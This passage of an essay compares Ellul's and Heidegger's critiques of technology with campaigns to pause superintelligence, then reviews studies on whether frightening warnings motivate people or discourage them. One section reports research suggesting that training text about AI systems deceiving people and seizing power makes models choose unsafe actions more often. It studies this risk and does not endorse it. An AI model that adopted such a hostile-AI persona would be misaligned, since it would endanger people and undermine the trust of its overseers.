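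The most recent reply is by Li and Hu (2025), in *Heidegger on Freedom and Technology*. They point out that for Heidegger every destining is historical. Enframing replaced an earlier way of seeing, so another way is always possible, and the gravest danger is that enframing hides the alternatives. They write that finding ourselves inside enframing is our destiny, but "not a despairing fate". They add that people can freely choose among such horizons. This claim is harder to accept, because in *The Turning* people choose neither the next destining nor when it arrives. Li and Hu deliberately rely on the earlier lecture and avoid Heidegger's more obscure writings, which makes their reading of him more attractive but probably less accurate.

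These replies rebut the charge that Heidegger was a fatalist about human freedom, but they do much less to rebut the charge that he has no programme. Feenberg wanted to know how a society could get better machines, and a critic can accept that destining compels nobody and still find no answer to that question in Heidegger. Peck more or less concedes this by proposing to combine the two thinkers, with Heidegger explaining why we should question technology and Feenberg supplying the reforms.

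### Four questions

The pause campaigners differ from both men, but the differences are not all of the same size.

| | Ellul | Heidegger | Pause campaigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the technology? | Everyone's preference for the most efficient method, with each method calling for others | A way of seeing that nobody chose, in which everything is stock | Companies and states that expect to gain and underrate the danger |
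| Who could change its course? | Large numbers of people who recognise the threat, or God | Nobody directly, though people can help to prepare a change | A few governments, above all the United States and China |
| By what means? | Awareness, refusal of the roles that society assigns, action outside the state | Thinking, poetry, using devices without depending on them | Public pressure, a treaty, limits on computing power, inspections |
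| What counts as success? | People remain free | People see that enframing is one way of seeing among others | Nobody builds superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe |

AI campaigners differ most from Ellul and Heidegger on who could act and how. The campaigners can say which governments should act, which chips should be controlled and how many inspections they want. Ellul distrusted the state too much to give it the job of controlling technology, and Heidegger thought no conference could do it.

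People tend to misdescribe the break in the last row. Campaigners are asking for much less than Ellul or Heidegger wanted. They want the world to go without one machine for some decades, and many of them are enthusiastic about most others. Ellul and Heidegger doubted that anyone could redirect modern technology as a whole, which doesn't imply that nobody can stop a particular device. Someone could consistently believe that no government will ever get rid of the motor car and still campaign to get the lead out of petrol, as people successfully did. The campaigners haven't refuted the older critics, because they answer a narrower question. For the same reason, the older critics' pessimism is weak evidence that a pause will fail.

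The older critics left a great deal for individuals to do but almost nothing for negotiators, so it is also a caricature to say that they left nothing to be done.

### Whether a race is autonomy under another name

Ellul could point to the race for superintelligence as his best example. In the game described earlier, both states build when their leaders think the danger is small, although neither wants the result. Elon Musk reportedly joined the race because it would happen without him, which is almost a paraphrase of Soustelle. In a comparison Ellul would have liked, Lewin says that free individual choices look, from far enough away, like an ant colony trying to build as big a hill as it can.

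Thomson, a Heideggerian, applies this kind of doubt to the pause campaign in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*. He compares the 2023 open letter with a 1945 petition by the physicist Leo Szilard, which asked President Truman to demonstrate the atomic bomb before using it on people. By Thomson's count, Szilard's petition had 67 signatures, and the army classified it as secret. The 2023 letter had about 500 times as many, and the AI laboratories carried on with their work. Thomson doubts that humanity could suspend AI development even if it reached a broad consensus that it should. His precedent is nuclear weapons, which states went on improving even though most of the world agreed that nobody should use them again.

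Campaigners can reply that a race is a set of incentives that a treaty with inspections is designed to change. In the game, if both states have stopped and their leaders think the danger is high enough, neither has a reason to start again. Ellul's claim that technology is autonomous does not depend on rivalry. If he was right, even a world government with no rivals would build superintelligence, merely because it could. Campaigners think such a government would not build it if it understood the risk.

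Nixon's decision on biological weapons seems to support the campaigners, since germ weapons were possible and he gave them up. An admirer of Ellul would answer that Nixon's advisers thought nuclear weapons worked better, so efficiency had decided the matter as usual. But this answer helps the campaigners, because a weapon that kills its owner is about as inefficient as a weapon can be. Even people who cared only about efficiency would refuse to build it if they believed the warning. Thomson, despite his doubts, also credits generations of activists with building the consensus against using nuclear weapons.

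### Whether inspectors would be part of the problem

Another objection is that attempts to control technique end up extending it, which Ellul explains by the old principle that "A technical problem demands a technical solution." He would have recognised this pattern throughout Scher and colleagues' plan, from the search for chips to the limits on research. His discussion of the police is even closer to the plan. He wrote that efficient police must keep everyone under supervision to be sure of catching the few who break the law, and he expected them to do it discreetly.

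The proposed treaty shows how one control can require another. It would let people keep up to sixteen advanced chips without supervision. If the computing needed for a given level of AI keeps falling by two-thirds each year, one chip will do what sixteen do today in about two and a half years. Inspectors would then have to check offices and eventually homes as well as data centres, unless governments also restricted research. Scher and colleagues reluctantly proposed such restrictions, as Ellul would have predicted.

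Their defence is that a race threatens freedom more than surveillance of chips does. This is a strong argument if superintelligence is as powerful as they think, and Ellul would have had to take it seriously because he cared about freedom above all. Campaigners could add that they never objected to technique as such, so they needn't be embarrassed that their treaty is technique, as a follower of Ellul who signed it would be. They still have a practical problem, because governments rarely give up surveillance powers when the original reason for them lapses, and this halt might last for decades.

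### Whether a treaty would miss the point

Heidegger would have had a different complaint, that a treaty could succeed completely and still leave the source of the danger in place. He said something like this about hydrogen bombs in the 1955 speech. Even if they never went off and human life survived, he thought, an uncanny change in the world would be moving upon us. People in a world that had banned superintelligence would still regard rivers as power supplies and one another as staff. They would also have a register of every advanced chip on Earth, which is itself a clear case of treating the world as inventory.

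Heidegger's objection also applies to the alignment research that a pause is meant to make time for. He observed that the more technology threatens to slip from human control, the more urgently people want to master it, and he thought this wish for mastery was part of enframing. On his view, a laboratory that solved alignment would have extended enframing.

Campaigners can reply that people have to be alive to think. Whatever Heidegger hoped for needs human beings to prepare for it, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, there would be none left. On this view, preventing the catastrophe is worthwhile even if the way of thinking that led to it persists. Thomson comes close to agreeing about the value of time, because he thinks we can see what is important in the present alarm only by stepping back, at least briefly, from the growing demand to act at once. The letter he doubts would work asked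 the laboratories for six months in which to do something similar.

The reply would not have fully satisfied Heidegger, and it shouldn't have if he was right that the danger comes from seeing everything as stock. A civilisation that sees the world that way will presumably go on inventing things it then has to ban, and every ban will have to hold. Campaigners explain this pattern only by money, rivalry and ignorance. They may not need a deeper explanation to stop superintelligence, but they would need one to know whether the next treaty will be harder to get than this one.

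## Whether alarming messages lead to action or resignation

Campaigners for a pause believe that a few governments could stop superintelligence. Someone who reads their warnings may come away believing that nobody can stop it, because "everyone dies" is easier to remember than a draft treaty. Whether Amodei is right that belief in doom is self-fulfilling depends on how often this happens and what such readers do next.

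Psychologists have studied frightening messages since at least 1953, when Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students lectures on tooth decay. The mildest lecture changed the habits of more students than the most frightening one did. Many later experiments contradicted this result, and researchers have argued ever since about when fear works.

### Controlling the danger or the fear

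The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the best-known explanation, the extended parallel process model. In this model, people who hear a frightening message first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they judge whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

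Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, writes that people frightened by a warning "either control the danger or control their fear". Those who think the recommended response would work and that they can carry it out deal with the danger. Others try to relieve their fear. Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, argued that fear by itself leads people to reject a message, while their beliefs about the threat and the response lead them to accept it. According to ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the theory, people who can do nothing about a risk distance themselves from it emotionally or deny it.

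If a doctor shows a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung and gives him nicotine patches that he believes will work, he will probably try them. If she shows him only the photograph, he may skip his next appointment or decide that doctors exaggerate.

So a warning that seems to offer no remedy could produce sceptics as well as fatalists. Someone who hears that AI will kill everybody, and sees no way to prevent it, might find it more comfortable to dismiss the idea as silly. This reaction would resemble the backlash Amodei describes, although he blames the messengers' style.

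Superintelligence doesn't fit the model well, because a citizen can't sign a treaty herself. She has to believe that a treaty would work, that governments might agree to one, and that her own letter or vote would help a little. A warning can persuade her of the danger without persuading her of all three.

### What fear does in experiments

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the frightening message would be closer to its advice about 58 percent of the time.

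| Messages compared | Effect (standard deviations) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| All frightening messages | 0.29 | 248 |
| With a statement that the response works or that people can do it | 0.43 | 92 |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 154 |
| Asking for a one-time act, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 82 |
| Asking for a repeated act, such as exercise | 0.21 | 166 |
| High fear instead of moderate fear | −0.05 | 21 |

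These results support a weak version of Witte's model and count against a strong one. Messages worked about twice as well when they included something encouraging about the response, but they still worked a little without it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired.

The last row bears on Dupuy's suspicion that people ignore a merely possible disaster. On average, making a moderately frightening message more frightening did not make it more effective, though there were only 21 samples and their results varied widely. The comparison was between levels of fear, not between how certain the harm sounded. Still, a prophet who exaggerates risks losing people's trust, and these experiments give little reason to expect that exaggeration would make a warning much more effective.

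The experiments don't show that fatalistic messages are harmless. Most of them were about health, where a message can leave out that brushing your teeth works because people already know it does. That is different from telling people that nothing will work.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. The effect was stronger when people were told that the recommended response worked. Telling them that they were capable of it had no detectable additional effect, which surprised Bigsby and Albarracín because the leading theories say that both matter. Only one experiment in their collection varied the two kinds of reassurance independently, so the theories may still be right that both matter.

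The messages closest to fatalism, tested in eight comparisons with 543 people, said that the recommended action didn't work well and was hard to do. The estimated effect pointed towards discouragement but was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that researchers rarely test such messages because discouraging people from protecting themselves seems unethical. That is a good reason, but it leaves the least evidence about the kind of message Amodei worries about.

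Three other features of these studies make it hard to apply them to AI:

- In about four-fifths of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples, researchers measured the outcome on the same day, and despair may take longer than an afternoon.
- Messages that stressed only how terrible a harm would be improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain. Messages that also stressed the hearer's own risk did change behaviour. Warnings of extinction are strong on severity, but many people don't feel that extinction could happen to them.
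- In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, frightening messages about the environment had an effect of only 0.06. There were just eleven such comparisons, but the environment is the topic most like AI, since one person's efforts make little difference to it.

People's stated intentions are also a poor guide to their actions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and reported that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies counted vaccinations, and it found that adding fear to a leaflet-style presentation about tetanus made no difference to the number of people vaccinated.

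### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate campaigners have argued for years about "doom and gloom", and researchers have tested such messages on a much larger scale for climate change than for AI. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short exercises or to a control group that read a literary passage. In one exercise, people read bleak messages about the consequences of climate change.

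Afterwards, everyone rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. They could then complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-screening task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page finished. This last measure is valuable because it took some effort.

The gloomy messages increased willingness to share by 12.1 percent, more than any other exercise did, but they reduced the number of trees people planted. They therefore worked best for the action that took the least effort. They also reduced support for climate policies among people who started out with low or moderate belief in climate change, some of the people campaigners most need to persuade.

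Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the bleak messages may have made planting a few trees seem futile against so large a problem. That would be a kind of fatalism, but they offer other explanations too. The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so people may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, while five other exercises, none of them the bleak messages, increased planting.

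There is also a more sensible reason not to plant trees. Someone who has just learned how big the problem is might conclude that it needs carbon taxes, not saplings. The tree-planting task doesn't distinguish between refusing a small, ineffective action and believing that no action works. A similar ambiguity affects a later tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which found that telling people their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour.

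In *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues (2019) surveyed Americans and distinguished two kinds of doubt about climate change. Pessimists doubted that humanity would do enough about it, while fatalists thought humans couldn't affect it because it was in the hands of God or nature. The pessimists tended to support climate policy more and to be readier for political action, while the fatalists tended to support climate policy less. The distinction between pessimism and fatalism therefore does seem to matter in practice.

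But these are correlations. People who dislike climate policy may say that nothing can be done because it gives them an excuse to do nothing. And even if fatalism does make people passive, the survey doesn't show that warnings made them fatalists. Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate anxiety, and 56 percent agreed that humanity was doomed. This distress was correlated with a feeling that governments were failing. Young people could have concluded that humanity was doomed by watching governments rather than by hearing warnings.

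### Headlines about extinction

Experiments on warnings about AI are much rarer. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some read five news headlines about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

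A common complaint about warnings of AI catastrophe concerns distraction rather than fatalism. The philosophical article *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called narratives of extinction "fearmongering" and "not constructive". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, and similarly argue that speculation about machines escaping control gets in the way of regulating the harms AI already does.

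Hoes and Gilardi found that the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They found no consistent sign that the headlines made people care less about present harms. In one experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms slightly lower, but this did not recur when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

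The complaint about distraction could still be true of officials or donors, who have limited budgets, even if it is false of newspaper readers. Bareis and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with policy, point out that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction in a speech in 2023. The British government held an international summit on AI safety two months later. These officials did not react to the warning as though nothing could be done.

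Hoes and Gilardi's result only begins to answer the question of fatalism, because someone who believes AI could cause a catastrophe might want a treaty, give up, or forget about it. They also did not compare headlines that name a remedy with headlines that don't, which is the comparison needed to test Witte's model. They did ask people in the earlier experiments about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development, but their main conclusions are about beliefs.

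### What people tell pollsters

Polls show that many people want AI development to slow down, though the level of support evidently depends a good deal on how the question is worded. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov found that 69 percent of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. YouGov told respondents in the question that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed a letter asking for one. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked its own version of the question soon afterwards, about half were in favour and a quarter against.

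Later polls found similar results. Gallup reported in 2025 that 80 percent of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published that October, only 5 percent favoured the current approach of fast development with little regulation, while 64 percent said nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it. The institute campaigns for such limits, so its wording deserves extra suspicion, but its findings fit the others.

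Pollsters ask less often whether people think the technology can be stopped. The Pew Research Center came closest in 2025, when more than half of American adults told it they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. People may feel powerless about the software at work and still think that governments could forbid superintelligence, so the Pew result doesn't measure fatalism about catastrophe. But it suggests that many people would have trouble answering Witte's question about whether they can do anything.

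People also often don't act on the opinions they state. When it published its poll, the Future of Life Institute invited people to sign a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it could be built safely. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year. If the poll was right, roughly 170 million American adults agreed with something like it, so even if every signature had come from the United States, fewer than one in a thousand of them had signed. We can't attribute this to fatalism, because most people had probably never heard of the statement, and others were presumably busy. But politicians notice letters and votes more than poll responses.

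People can respond differently to the same alarming conclusion. In *(Somewhat) More Optimistic*, Smith (2026) describes how writing a book on AI and extinction convinced him that doom was inevitable. A friend who had reached much the same view from podcasts thought he might as well sell up, move to the country and enjoy the time he had left. Smith finished the book, which argues for a pause.

Smith says the numbers were too high, yet the risk assessment he and his co-author commissioned put the chance of extinction by 2070 at 12.8 percent. That is a terrible risk, but far from a certainty. His account sounds more like despair than calculation, and the same may be true of some readers distressed by "Death With Dignity." His mood improved when he read researchers who thought alignment might be possible and found reasons to think regulation was feasible. Witte's model would predict that improvement,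 although Smith admits that he became optimistic before he found the reasons.

### Fear of the other side

A prophecy can also help to fulfil itself by spurring people to act. In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December they co-founded OpenAI, which became one of the leading competitors in the race for superintelligence.

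Altman believed that somebody would build powerful AI whatever he did, so he helped build it. OpenAI's later success drew in other companies, including Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. Perhaps Google would have built powerful AI just as quickly without them, but it released its own chatbot to the public only after OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows that fear of a rival can have this effect even when it is unfounded. American politicians and journalists warned that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States nevertheless went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up. The warnings therefore helped to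 enlarge the Soviet arsenal.

Warnings that China is about to build superintelligence could do the same, and they differ from warnings that superintelligence will kill everyone. In the game between two states described earlier, each state is more willing to stop if it fears the machine, and more willing to build if it fears that its rival will never stop. A frightening description of the machine's power can encourage either response, because an official who hears that superintelligence could defeat all of humanity may remember mainly that it could defeat China.

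### Stories that AI systems learn from

Predictions about AI may influence AI systems as well as people, because AI companies train their systems on text that includes the predictions. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large collection of writing. If much of that writing describes AI systems that deceive people and seize power, a model that identifies itself as an AI system might come to behave the same way. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, discussed this possibility in 2025 under the name "self-fulfilling misalignment".

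In *Taken out of Context*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on descriptions of imaginary chatbots, one of which always answered in German. After enough training on varied paraphrases, a model told that it was this chatbot could answer in German, even though the descriptions contained no sample conversations.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on alignment directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, varying how much of the training text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. They then asked each version what it would do in situations with a safe and an unsafe option.

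A model trained on ordinary text chose the unsafe action 45 percent of the time. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised this to about half. Removing most discussion of AI lowered it to roughly a third, and adding documents in which AI systems behaved well lowered it to 9 percent. The later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant weakened these differences but did not remove them.

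If the result holds for larger models, Amodei's phrase is literally true in one respect, because descriptions of hostile AI make AI somewhat more hostile. The effect would not depend on anyone believing the descriptions, or on whether a warning is fatalist or carefully conditional, since both kinds of warning can tell the same story about an AI that exterminates humanity. Novelists and screenwriters have been writing such stories for a century.

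There are good reasons not to ask people to stop writing about the danger. Choosing between two written options is very different from trying to take over the world, and nobody knows how much the effect matters in a system as capable as the leading ones. Each author also contributes only a tiny part of the training text. Most importantly, companies choose what their models read. Tice and colleagues' largest improvement came from adding good examples rather than removing bad ones, and any company could already do the same even if people keep writing warnings.

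### Amodei's claim

Amodei's claim depends on the idea that fatalists do less, and surveys on climate change give that idea some support. The evidence that warnings make people fatalists is weaker. Experiments show that frightening messages usually move people a little towards the recommended action, and the best evidence of discouragement, the drop in tree planting, has several possible explanations. His claim also requires that warnings discourage more effort than they prompt, and no study reviewed here compares the two.

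That balance could also depend on a few hundred researchers and officials, who matter much more than the general public. Most of the public was never going to work on alignment or draft a treaty, so a slight change in their mood matters mainly through politics. Experiments on students are weak evidence about how the researchers and officials react. Ladish met one researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's pessimism, and in a field this small a dozen such cases would be a serious loss. But the same post also convinced one reader to start working on alignment.

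Belief in doom may well be self-fulfilling for some people, but nobody has shown that it is overall. There is better evidence that the belief that somebody will build superintelligence whatever we do is self-fulfilling. Altman's email shows that belief leading to a company, and the missile gap shows how such beliefs can reinforce each other.

### Which wording works best

None of the experiments compared "everyone will die" with "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", so any advice about wording has to be inferred from results on messages about smoking, vaccines and the climate. Those results still suggest fairly clearly that keeping the "if" is better than dropping it but isn't enough, because people learn what to avoid without learning that anyone can avoid it. A warning is likely to do better if it adds a reason to think the response would work. For example, "If anyone builds it, everyone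 dies" could be followed by the fact that training such a system takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that inspectors can find.

Bareis and colleagues borrow the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's phrase "radical foreshortening of the conditional" to describe a fault in arguments about future technology. Nordmann means that a writer starts with "if this were possible" and is soon discussing what to do about it as though it were already here. Campaigners also have a practical reason to avoid this, since an audience can see from the "if" where it could intervene.

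Asking for something people can do once, such as writing to a legislator before a particular vote, also seems sensible, since messages that recommended a single act worked better than those that recommended a habit. Extra gore probably doesn't help. Bleak messages may be useful for getting people to share something, but the climate tournament suggests not showing them to sceptics when the aim is to win support for a policy.

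Honest pessimists can follow most of this advice. Yudkowsky and Soares may think that governments probably won't sign a treaty, but they can truthfully say that a treaty would greatly reduce the risk. That kind of reassurance helped in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis. They would mislead people only if they implied that a treaty was likely. It is harder to tell a citizen honestly that her letter will matter, so campaigners may have to say that large numbers of letters sometimes do.

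MIRI could test much of this with the advertising campaign it has already launched. It could randomly show each viewer one of two versions of its video, one that ends with the danger and one that explains how an agreement would work, and count how many viewers of each contact a legislator in the following month. If 1 percent did so after one version and 1.5 percent after the other, about 7,700 viewers of each would normally be enough to detect the difference.
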